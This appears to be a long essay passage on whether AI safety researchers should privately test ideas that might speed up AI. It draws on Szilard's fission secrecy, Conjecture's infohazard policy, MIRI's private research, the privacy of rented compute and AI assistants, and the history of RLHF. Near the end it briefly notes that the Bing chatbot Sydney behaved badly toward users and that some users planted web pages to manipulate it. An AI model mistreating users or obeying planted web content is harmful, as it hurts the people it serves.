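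In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made their own measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reconstructs it from the original reports. Bothe and Jensen packed bricks of Siemens graphite into a sphere around a neutron source and measured how far the neutrons travelled, which gave an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. They burned some of the graphite and found that impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, leaving 7.5 for the carbon itself, give or take 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work with at most 7.8, which was within their margin of error. Bothe nevertheless concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

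The true figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. Part of Bothe's error came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Much of the boron escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, so the ash made the graphite seem purer than it was, and Bothe attributed the boron's absorption to carbon. He also used an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as did Fermi's team. According to Park and colleagues, Fermi's 3.0 was close to the true figure largely by luck. Impurities in his graphite should have raised his result, but flaws in his method hid their effect. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

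Fermi had also burned graphite, two weeks before Bothe. His ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as a separate chemical measurement of the boron predicted. Szilard guessed that the boron had escaped, and kept pressing the graphite companies about it even after one of their physicists told him the loss would be small. Bothe had no such warning, because an earlier analysis of German graphite had found no boron at all. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found boron in April 1941, but Bothe apparently never heard about this directly. The German army had ordered the project's scientists to keep results secret even from one another.

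### Did the secrecy matter?

Weart thought that publishing the American carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. Ord writes that once someone had made a wrong measurement, it was hard to see any need to repeat it. A published value of 3.0 would have given the Germans a reason to repeat theirs. In 2023, Popp and de Klerk thought the German decision against carbon was scientifically weak and delayed the project by two years. They cited a 1947 exchange in which Siemens said it could have made purer graphite.

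Newer work suggests the opposite. Park and colleagues calculate that the Siemens graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million, compared with 3.4 for the least pure graphite that Fermi's team tested. Even the Americans had only marginal graphite until 1942, when they found unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, at an oil company in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and badly needed its own coke for steel. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it already knew about the boron and still judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) calls the choice of heavy water correct, so two of these historians have changed their minds. The paper adds that Germany never started a bomb programme.

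Two published results also suggest that secrecy made little difference. In 1940 Soviet physicists reported in the *Physical Review* how well graphite slows neutrons, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed this result noticed it. In June 1940 the same journal printed an American discovery that pointed to plutonium, a second material for bombs. German physicists read the paper that summer and learned which element to look for, according to Popp and colleagues, but they had no working machine that could make enough of it to study.

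The argument that secrecy changed little is now stronger, because it rests on what the Germans could have built as well as what they knew. But Szilard could not have known in 1940 that German graphite was so impure. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Grace, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also hurt the Allies. British scientists, too, got a wrong value for graphite, and they dismissed the material until the Americans told them about the mistake.

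### Testing, apart from publishing

The physicists argued for over a year about whether to publish their results, but hardly at all about whether to run the experiments. Szilard, the most worried of them, went into debt to run his. He had two good reasons that a researcher with a private AI idea may lack. First, he expected Fermi and Joliot to try the experiment anyway, and three groups did find the neutrons within weeks of each other, so skipping it would have delayed the discovery very little. Second, he knew how he would act on either result. If there were neutrons, he would campaign for secrecy and try to get governments to act. If there were none, he could stop worrying.

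The warning's effect is less clear. Wellerstein told Grace that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt probably had little effect on when the bomb was built, and that the decisive push came from a British report in 1941. He thought Szilard's most important contribution was the habit of secrecy. After the plutonium paper appeared, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks a committee of physicists controlled what American journals published on the subject.

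A successful test also led Szilard to become more involved in the research. He had started out hoping to keep chain reactions from Hitler, and in December 1942 he stood beside Fermi in Chicago when the world's first reactor started up. He shook Fermi's hand and said it would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind". Fear of a German bomb explains his growing involvement better than ambition does, but each success still gave him a reason to run a larger experiment.

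Most of the differences between AI and this case make secrecy harder. Szilard could reach nearly everyone who mattered with a few letters and cables, and a single editor handled almost every important physics paper in America, whereas thousands of people can test an idea about language models on rented processors. The physicists were also trying to measure one number, and everyone in the field could see what a high enough value would mean. Most AI methods make training somewhat cheaper or a model somewhat better, so researchers rarely get a result that would persuade all of them at once to keep quiet.

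In another respect, uranium was safer to test than some AI ideas are. Even after physicists knew that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, building a bomb took a huge programme. The American one cost $1.8 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, by Ord's figures. Some AI ideas, such as better agent software, can be put to use without an effort on that scale.

Ord himself warns against using the bomb as a guide to technologies such as AI, since the world is not on the brink of total war and companies may do more of the work. The war mattered a great deal to the physicists. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory that had produced the plutonium paper, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now accepted it because the country was practically at war. By then American physicists largely agreed on whom they were hiding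 their results from, but safety researchers have no such agreement, and many have friends at the AI labs whose progress worries them.

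## Keeping an experiment private

In 1939 Szilard needed to persuade physicists in several countries to keep quiet about nuclear fission. A researcher with an AI idea may have no one to persuade, because they can write the code and run the test without telling anyone. But the test leaves files and records, and some may be on other people's computers.

### Degrees of privacy

How private an experiment is depends on who knows about it, whose computers it runs on and what it leaves behind.

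| How the researcher runs the test | Who else could learn about it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on a computer that never goes online | Anyone who gets hold of the computer | Code, logs and trained models on one disk |
| Alone, on a computer with online backups | The backup company, or anyone who breaks into the account | Copies of the files, often including old versions |
| Alone, on rented processors | The company that owns the processors | The files, until someone deletes them, and billing records |
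| With a commercial AI assistant | The company that runs the assistant, which may be an AI lab | Chat records with the researcher's questions, code and perhaps results |
| With named colleagues | The colleagues, and anyone they tell | Messages, shared documents and the colleagues' memories |

People can learn part of a private experiment without learning the rest. A company that rents out processors can see from its billing records that a customer used an H100 for 100 hours, which reveals almost nothing about the experiment. A friend who hears "it worked" learns the result but not the method. Someone who finds the trained model can work out the network's design, but probably not which learning rate schedule produced it.

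The researcher can delete the code and the model after the test so that nobody can steal them, but anyone who remembers a simple method can rewrite the code in a day. Deletion also makes mistakes harder to find. If a bug caused the success, the researcher has destroyed the evidence and may keep a worthless idea secret for years.

### Conjecture's rules

Few organisations have published rules for keeping capability ideas secret. Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in March 2022, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* that July. The policy covers information that could bring AGI closer, and is meant to prevent accidental leaks rather than stop spies.

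Staff at Conjecture mark every project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other organisation, and anyone may hear about a public one. A private experiment, in the sense used in this debate, would therefore be "secret" at Conjecture.

Suppose an employee thinks of a way to train networks faster. Under the policy, the project would go through these steps:

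1. The employee asks the company's "infohazard coordinator" to start a secret project. The coordinator normally agrees and has to justify any refusal. New projects that could conceivably lead to capability progress start as secret by default.
2. The coordinator and the project's leader discuss what the project covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who should know.
3. They create an access document that lists everyone who knows, along with any facts that members may share more widely. They move all written material to a folder that only those people can open.
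4. To let someone else in, a member first asks the project's leader. Every other member then has a chance to object, and the coordinator has the last word.
5. To make the project private, all the members and the coordinator must agree. To make it public after that, the members must again agree unanimously and also get approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

Conjecture treats more than code and methods as dangerous. Staff may not reveal that the company uses a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique. They should also talk rather than write where possible, and remember that readers may still find deleted paragraphs in a Google document's editing history. A researcher can avoid writing down an untested idea, but has to write it as code to run an experiment.

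The coordinator knows every secret in the company. This gives staff someone to ask and the company an overview of its own work, but one mistake by the coordinator could expose everything. A commenter on the policy also worried that if the coordinator is always busy, a team may put off consulting a colleague for months and then discover that the colleague could have saved it a lot of time.

Conjecture also considered a case much like Donald's, in which an employee on a public project thinks of some experiments but worries that they might raise capability. Conjecture suggests that the employee talk to the project's leader or the coordinator, and that they assume there is a risk if they aren't sure. They could then spin off a secret project to find out how hazardous the experiments are. The company can make the experiments public if they turn out to be safe. Otherwise they stay secret, and in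 a bad enough case the original project becomes secret too.

This is qualified support for private testing from people who worry a great deal about speeding up AI. But the employee doesn't make the decision alone, and the secret project could begin with reading and calculation rather than a training run. An independent researcher has no coordinator and would have to choose someone to act as one.

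Conjecture makes an exception for ideas that would help alignment and have only a very small chance of boosting capabilities. Employees can discuss these ideas without treating them as secret, though anyone in doubt should go back to the cautious procedure. Conjecture's reasons are that a policy has to be practical and that researchers do better work when they share information. Without some exception, staff would have to keep almost everything secret.

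But Conjecture doesn't say how small "very small" is, and its advice is based only on how likely a boost is, not how big it would be. An idea with a 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI six months closer brings it 1.8 days closer on average, compared with 0.3 days for an idea with a 30% chance of bringing it one day closer. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would talk freely about the first idea and hide the second.

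### The arithmetic of a shared secret

Conjecture limits who knows each secret because "trust does not scale". Suppose each person has a probability *p* of keeping all the company's secrets. If people's lapses are independent, so that one person's lapse doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely, the probability that *n* people all keep them is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Conjecture gives the results for thirty people, and the same formula gives them for smaller groups:

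| Chance that each person keeps every secret | 3 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |

The percentages for individuals are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often safety researchers leak. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because colleagues share habits, managers and chat servers. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of staying healthy, in which case nobody talks, and otherwise falls apart, in which case everybody does. Each person still has a 95% chance of keeping the secrets, but the chance that all thirty do is also 95%, compared with 21% if they acted independently. So a close-knit group could keep secrets much better than the formula predicts.

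The formula also treats everyone as equally reliable. If 29 people each keep the secrets with probability 99% and the thirtieth with probability 50%, the chance that all thirty keep them is 37%, about half what it would be if everyone were 99% reliable. A researcher choosing whom to tell should worry more about the least reliable person than about the average.

A secret is also more likely to leak the longer it has to be kept. If three people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret through any given year, the chance that all three keep it for ten years is 0.99^30, which is again 74%. An idea that could matter for a decade needs more protection than one that a lab will probably publish next spring.

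Conjecture asks staff not to make exceptions to secrecy for romantic partners. An employee may have good reason to trust a partner, but telling that partner would make everyone else on the project depend on someone they hadn't chosen to trust.

The company expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on people, and thought that those who were stressed or isolated were more likely to reveal secrets. It considered telling a trusted friend only the outline of a project, so that the friend could give emotional support. A researcher who tells nobody keeps the number of people who know as small as possible, but has to do without that support.

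### What became of the policy

Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, reported that the policy bound all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but none had publicly committed to anything similar, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. Conjecture had hoped that shared rules would let organisations exchange secrets more confidently, which requires at least two organisations to adopt them.

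Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is a lightly edited version of the company's policy, with job titles in place of the names of the coordinator's designated successors. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, who led the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. It is unclear whether staff still follow the policy and who, if anyone, replaced him as coordinator.

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, and threatened to dismiss anyone who broke it on purpose, including senior leaders. But a company's leaders can usually change its internal policies, so someone who shares a capability idea with the company has to trust its future leaders as well as its present ones.

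### MIRI's private research

MIRI had adopted a broader policy of secrecy four years before Conjecture. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction the outlet had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

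The policy covered some private experiments. In 2017, MIRI had started research that aimed to replace gradient descent with methods that people could understand and direct more easily. The work included building software to test the researchers' intuitions.

MIRI thought it was very hard to predict whether success in its research would also help capability, and gave two examples to explain why. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own discoveries would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

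It also expected secrecy to help people think. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

This complicates the complaint that secrecy makes people afraid to think. Sharing a secret within a group can leave its members freer to talk to one another, though someone who tells no one gets no such benefit. But MIRI's evidence came from its own staff's impressions, and people often enjoy retreats and feel productive at them for other reasons.

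MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit researchers and judge whether they were suitable, to get useful criticism from outside, and to persuade donors that its work was worth funding. Other safety researchers would learn less from MIRI, and staff would have to spend time and effort on keeping work secret. MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its research considerably overall.

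Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They gave it up partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute was prioritizing policy and public communication over research.

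Nobody can say how much secrecy contributed to the failure. Soares did not list it as a cause, and a project this ambitious could easily have failed in public. Secrecy might have contributed to one of the causes he listed, if an outsider would have noticed a mistake that the staff missed. But the speed-up expected from secrecy clearly wasn't enough, since MIRI gave slowness as a reason for stopping.

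### Criticism that comes too late

Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, described a later project in more detail in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue. Soares mentored Kwa's small team, which was studying idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. He kept most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because they were close to capability insights and he thought the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

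The team needed Soares's approval to pass on anything he did share. This rule was hard to apply. If Soares suggested a way of looking at a problem and a team member used it to reach a new conclusion, they would need a long conversation about where each part came from before telling anyone. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything at all.

Near the end of the project, the team talked to an outside researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. This resembles Placzek's correction of the uranium experiment, except that Placzek's correction came within months, and Kwa's team had been working for about a year.

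Kwa thought the team had been too careful. The team worried that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI, but Kwa didn't think they had enough evidence for this. A member of the team later explained that if the team had only a small chance of a big success, but sharing its ideas carried a fixed 15% chance of greatly advancing AI capabilities, the project could do more harm than good. The same person admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in a case like this.

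Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, the shortage of concrete problems to work on, and poor communication with Soares, who met the team for only one week in six. Publishing might not have brought much more criticism. A LessWrong commenter said that few people outside MIRI had checked its work even when it was public, because most academics and companies weren't interested.

A researcher could keep an experiment private and still get much of the benefit of outside criticism by telling one person who knows enough to find the mistake. A careful reader can find a badly tuned baseline or a bug in a short program in an afternoon, whereas Kwa's team needed someone to question the purpose of a whole year's work.

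Kwa suggested working in public until the results become impressive, and only then going private. He thought his team was unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once. This approach suits slow theoretical research better than a test of a finished idea, where the first good result could come overnight. It also leaves the earlier work public, which is the "95% public" problem that a commenter raised in Donald's thread.

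### What outsiders can judge

Donors have the same difficulty as critics. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of the institute's recent work and what it had cost. They accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but wanted to know at least what kind of project each was, how many hours staff had spent on it and whether it was still going.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the institute didn't publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it wanted secrecy. The employee called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. This may be true, but people who can't see the research can't check the claim.

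A sceptical donor on LessWrong listed other reasons an organisation might publish nothing: it had failed to produce anything worth publishing, its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or they were doing something bad and wanted to hide it. An individual who claims to have a dangerous private result invites the same suspicions.

The reader suggests a compromise in which an organisation reports hours and types of project but not methods. Even this would reveal too much under Conjecture's rules, because ideally nobody without a need to know would learn how many secret projects exist. A researcher with a grant has to decide what to disclose before the experiment, because an unexplained month will raise questions if the funder expects a report on the year's work.

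### Sharing only with trusted researchers

Leake advised sharing work only with trusted alignment researchers, a middle course between publishing it and telling no one. She acknowledged that this would make alignment harder to solve, but preferred that to capability researchers reading everything.

She admitted that "there is currently no infrastructure" for sharing such work, and suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. She said that anyone who found this difficult could stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as playing the video game Factorio.

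Other forum users had described possible sharing systems. One wanted nondisclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet. Another proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely and promise not to use what they learned to advance capability.

There is little public evidence that anyone has built such a system. The procedures that exist are mostly internal to single organisations. A reply to the LessWrong question *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public* quoted Anthropic as saying that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and that it has a formal review for difficult cases. The reply didn't describe any way for an independent researcher to use that review.

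In *Writing* (May 2026), Tan guessed that labs have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too close to their capability secrets. Tan called this a huge gap that someone needed to address. If the guess is right, safety researchers at different labs may be repeating one another's private work, and a trusted network could prevent this duplication.

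Any such network would have to decide whom to trust. One of Leake's critics doubted that anyone could define "trusted alignment researchers" in a way that was principled and not self-serving. A safety researcher at a lab may be the best person to judge an idea but also work near the people who would use it.

Even colleagues with similar aims can disagree about who should be told confidential information. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two safety researchers and a programme manager had lost their jobs at the company after allegedly passing confidential information to outsiders who test AI. The three warned that their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026). A network that spanned several companies would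 face this problem constantly, because a member could follow the network's rules and still break their employer's.

### Rented processors

A researcher who tells nobody about an experiment may still need to run it on rented processors, which means copying the code and data to another company's machine. Encrypting the files protects them if someone steals the disk, but an ordinary processor has to work on unencrypted data, so whoever controls the machine could in principle read it. Some newer chips, including the H100, can protect data from the machine's owner while the program runs, if the provider offers this feature and the researcher sets it up correctly.

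A large cloud company has a strong commercial reason not to look through its customers' files, and a small training run would be hard to notice among thousands of others. The risk of someone looking is greater on a cheap marketplace where the machine may belong to a stranger. Some of the biggest cloud companies also develop AI models, so the researcher may be storing the idea with a company that could use it.

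The researcher's own mistakes are probably a bigger danger than a curious engineer. They might leave a storage folder open to the public, upload the code to a public repository, or use an experiment-tracking service whose pages anyone with the link can read. Before the first run, it's worth checking the privacy setting on each service and listing every place that will hold copies, so that the researcher can delete them afterwards.

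### AI assistants

Using an AI assistant reveals more about an experiment than renting a processor does, because the researcher has to explain the idea to the assistant. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a new training method sends the company that runs it the method, the code and the error messages. If an agent runs the whole test, the company's systems also handle the results. The company is often an AI lab, and the researcher may want to keep the idea from AI labs.

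What the company may do with these records depends on its terms. They can differ between personal accounts, business accounts and direct access for programmers, and companies change them. The researcher therefore needs to read the current terms for the exact service and account, and look for the answers to several questions:

- Does the company train its models on conversations, and can the customer refuse?
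- How long does it keep them, and does it keep copies after the customer deletes them?
- When may its staff or contractors read them?
- Do other rules apply if the customer rates an answer or an automatic filter flags the conversation?

Even if a setting stops the company from training on conversations, the company might still keep the text for a while to investigate misuse, and a court could order it to hand the text over.

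One conversation among millions is unlikely to attract an employee's attention. If the company trains on it, a future model's answers to someone else might include the method, though models are much less likely to memorize text that appears once in their training data than text that appears many times. The risk that someone finds the idea grows the longer the company keeps the conversation, because AI systems are making it easier to search huge amounts of text for useful ideas.

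The researcher can instead keep everything on their own computer by running an openly available model, but it will usually be less capable than the best commercial ones. They can also ask a commercial assistant for an ordinary training program and then add the new idea by hand, offline. If the idea is a three-line change to the learning rate schedule, the assistant writes only the standard code around it. But then the assistant can't find a bug in those three lines, or tune the new method by running hundreds of experiments overnight.

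A better test is usually harder to keep private because it is more likely to need rented hardware. Someone with a suitable graphics processor at home can train the smallest useful models without renting anything. But testing an idea at several larger sizes, which could show whether its benefit grows with scale, needs a chip like the H100, which few individuals own.

Ideas for agent software are the hardest to test privately. To find out whether a new version improves the best commercial model, the researcher has to connect the software to that model. The company that runs the model then receives the instructions for every step and produces all the answers, so it could reconstruct much of the method from its own records, even if the researcher never tells anyone about the experiment.

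## Testing an idea with or inside an AI lab

Someone who tests new agent software on a commercial model reveals most of the method to the lab that runs the model, and gets only test scores in return. A researcher might do better to approach a lab deliberately, by asking an employee whether the lab already knows the idea, giving the lab the idea to test, or joining its safety staff and testing the idea there.

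| Arrangement | What the researcher learns | What the lab learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an employee | Whether one person has heard of the idea, if that person is free to answer | The idea, if the employee passes it on |
| Give the lab the idea | Whatever the lab decides to report | The idea, and how well it works at any scale the lab will pay for |
| Test it as safety staff | The full result, and often whether colleagues have tried the idea before | The idea, the result and the code, and it employs someone who can make the method work |

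### Asking an employee

Someone who works at a lab might know immediately whether the lab already uses a method, which a private experiment can't reveal. One forum commenter, who had talked to people at DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, was very sure that many ideas for raising capability were already circulating there. The commenter tentatively suggested describing an idea to someone in one of those places and sharing it if that person thought it was unoriginal.

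But asking an employee whether the lab has tried an idea gives the idea away. The researcher has to describe most of the method to get a useful answer, because the lab is bound to have tried something as general as changing its learning rate schedule. If the employee has never heard of the method, the researcher has explained a new capability idea to someone who works at an AI lab.

Many employees can't say whether their lab already knows an idea, because labs expect them to keep training methods confidential. A careful employee would refuse to discuss any such idea, whether or not the lab used it. A less careful one might answer, but knows only part of what the lab knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab already knows 80 of every 100 ideas that safety researchers bring to it, and that a typical employee has heard of half of those 80. The employee will recognise 40 of the 100 ideas,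 and the lab will know 40 of the 60 that the employee doesn't recognise. So when the employee hasn't heard of an idea, there is still a two in three chance that the lab knows it.

A clear yes is much more useful. If the employee says everyone there tried the method two years ago and gave up on it, the researcher can probably stop worrying. If the employee says the lab uses it, the researcher has learned without running an experiment that it works, but still has to keep quiet, since other labs may not know about it.

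### Giving the lab the idea

A lab can test an idea on a model close in size to its best ones, so it can catch benefits that a small test might miss. It also has engineers who specialize in tuning training methods. Unfortunately, the same models and engineers let the lab use the method as soon as the test succeeds. If the method cuts training costs by 30%, the lab can put it in the next training run, while an outsider with the same result would still have to convince somebody to use it.

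Whether it is bad for a lab to adopt an idea depends on the idea. Donald's alarm for unfamiliar inputs protects people only if developers install it in the systems people use, so Donald wants labs to adopt it. But if the idea is a faster training method, the researcher fears that the lab will adopt it.

The researcher may also hear little back. Many companies refuse unsolicited ideas, or accept them only on terms that let the company use them freely. A lab that tests an idea has a commercial reason to keep a success quiet and little reason to report a failure, so a researcher who hears nothing for six months can't tell whether the idea worked, failed or was never read.

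### Joining the staff

A safety employee sees the whole result and can run the test on the lab's unreleased models. However, the lab usually owns what its staff invent, and confidentiality agreements usually stop them from taking it elsewhere. The employee also needs a manager's approval for a large run. Colleagues can often read the code, and they can also see dangerous results unless the lab has strict internal secrecy rules.

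People may also leave with what they know. A safety researcher who moves to another lab will still know that the method worked, even if a contract forbids them to mention it.

### Whether labs lack ideas or reasons

How much a lab gains from an outsider's idea depends on what was limiting the lab's progress. One participant in a LessWrong discussion often had ideas that it seemed nobody else might ever discover. Another replied that somebody at every AI lab has probably already thought of almost any capability idea an alignment researcher might have. This commenter thought most of those ideas aren't pursued because the person who has the idea doesn't decide what the company works on, or because the decision-makers don't believe in it enough to give it part of a limited research budget.

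The commenter gave o1 as an example. Its core ideas existed in 2022, but the commenter estimated that OpenAI took perhaps a year to build a prototype and two years to release a product. A lab can pursue only a few ideas at once, and choosing a bad one is costly, especially if the idea might work only at a very large scale, where one daring choice could ruin an expensive training run.

The commenter still thought safety researchers should avoid discussing capability ideas. When many people are talking about an idea, a leading researcher may hear a convincing argument for it, or keep thinking about it until they find a version worth trying. They may also be more willing to back a fashionable idea because it would be less embarrassing if it failed than if an obscure one did.

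If this is right, a successful test is more dangerous than talking about the idea, because it gives the people who control the compute a much better reason to use it on the idea. Even if five employees had thought of the idea years ago, that would be little comfort, because none of them had a result to show.

The argument is doubtful for several reasons. The commenter chose o1 after it had succeeded, and many other ideas for improving reasoning were around in 2022. The two years may mostly reflect difficult engineering, which the commenter acknowledged, and an outsider's small result wouldn't have made that engineering any easier. Nobody outside the labs can check whether their staff have already had most ideas. That claim is least plausible for unusual alignment theory, which few lab employees study.

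Testing a new idea also takes compute away from testing another. Suppose a lab can try 20 ideas a year at full scale and each has a 20% chance of working, so it expects 4 successes. An outsider then offers an idea with a good result from a small test, which gives it a 27% chance. If the lab tries it in place of one of the 20, it expects 4.07 successes. These numbers are invented, and they treat every success as equally valuable, which would be badly wrong if the outsider's idea were as important as the Transformer. For an ordinary idea, though, the small test's result speeds up the lab by much less than the method's full benefit.

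The argument is also much more convincing for full-scale runs, which are still scarce, than for small tests that an agent can run cheaply.

### How human feedback went from a safety idea to a product

RLHF, which trains AI on people's judgements, is the best example of what happens when safety researchers test an idea inside labs, because Christiano and his critics have publicly debated its effects.

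The model that learns people's preferences is called the reward model, and it gives each answer a score. If answer A gets the score *r*ᴬ and answer B gets *r*ᴮ, the probability that a person prefers A is modelled as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)))

If the scores are equal, this gives 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it gives 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. They then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually subtracting a penalty if it differs too much from the model they started with. Without the penalty, it may learn to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

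In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score, on eight robot tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of the seven Atari games, but it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

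These results gave other researchers a reason to believe in an idea they had dismissed. Christiano says that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He had considered using feedback generated by a program, which would have shown that the method could learn from a practical number of comparisons. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. A researcher testing the idea privately wouldn't have needed to convince anyone else and could have used the program.

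Christiano also tried the method on an LSTM language model in mid-2017, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Had he been working alone, he might have stopped there. At OpenAI, a larger team returned to language models in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of its members began applying it to them. The result could reach products without a leak because the people who could use it commercially worked for the same company.

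For its InstructGPT comparison, published in 2022, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts. They preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

People preferred the small model's answers to the big one's, but that doesn't mean it had as much knowledge. The training made models slightly worse on some standard language tests, until OpenAI mixed in some of the original kind of training text. Still, the effect on the product was large, because people pay for useful answers.

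The extra training for the 175-billion-parameter model took about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. That much computing would cost about $8,000 on an H100 at $2 an hour and 40% of its peak speed, though a model this large needs many chips at once. An outsider in 2022 could not have run the same test at any price, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters.

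### How much the work sped up AI

Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it. He thought it might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most during those years, but not among the top 10.

Christiano's main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, thought the effect was much bigger. Christiano thought that AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Oliver's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

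Much of the difference between Christiano's and Oliver's estimates comes from how much they thought new investment would hasten AGI. Oliver credited ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment, which was 2 to 5% of what Oliver guessed was the total invested in AI in 2023. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Oliver thought each of these dollars would hasten AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, which would raise Christiano's estimate to 3 to 10 weeks. Oliver then allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

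Both estimates are of ChatGPT's effect, not of RLHF's alone. Oliver attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would attribute much less to it, because he thought developers could have made a similar product by training on examples of good conversations.

The models that came closest to a direct comparison were text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Commenters on his post noted that the two models' training data might also have differed. One commenter thought ChatGPT became popular mostly because it was free and had a convenient chat window. Another had tried the older model in small Turing tests and found ChatGPT far better at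 conversation.

Oliver found new evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly towards users in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, training on examples alone was a poor substitute for RLHF. But this was only a guess, and someone replying to Oliver pointed out that Sydney, unlike ordinary chatbots, searched the web, where some users had planted pages to manipulate it.

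They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed the method anyway. Oliver said that no other lab focused on capability had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind had in fact described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Sparrow's team included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI, so it doesn't show that a lab without such connections would have developed the method.

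Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF without Christiano, his work can't have done much good either. Christiano replied that it matters whether people do something sooner, or in a different way. This is correct, but it applies equally to harm. A researcher who tests an idea at a lab can't take full credit for the safety benefit while discounting the danger because the lab would soon have found the method anyway.

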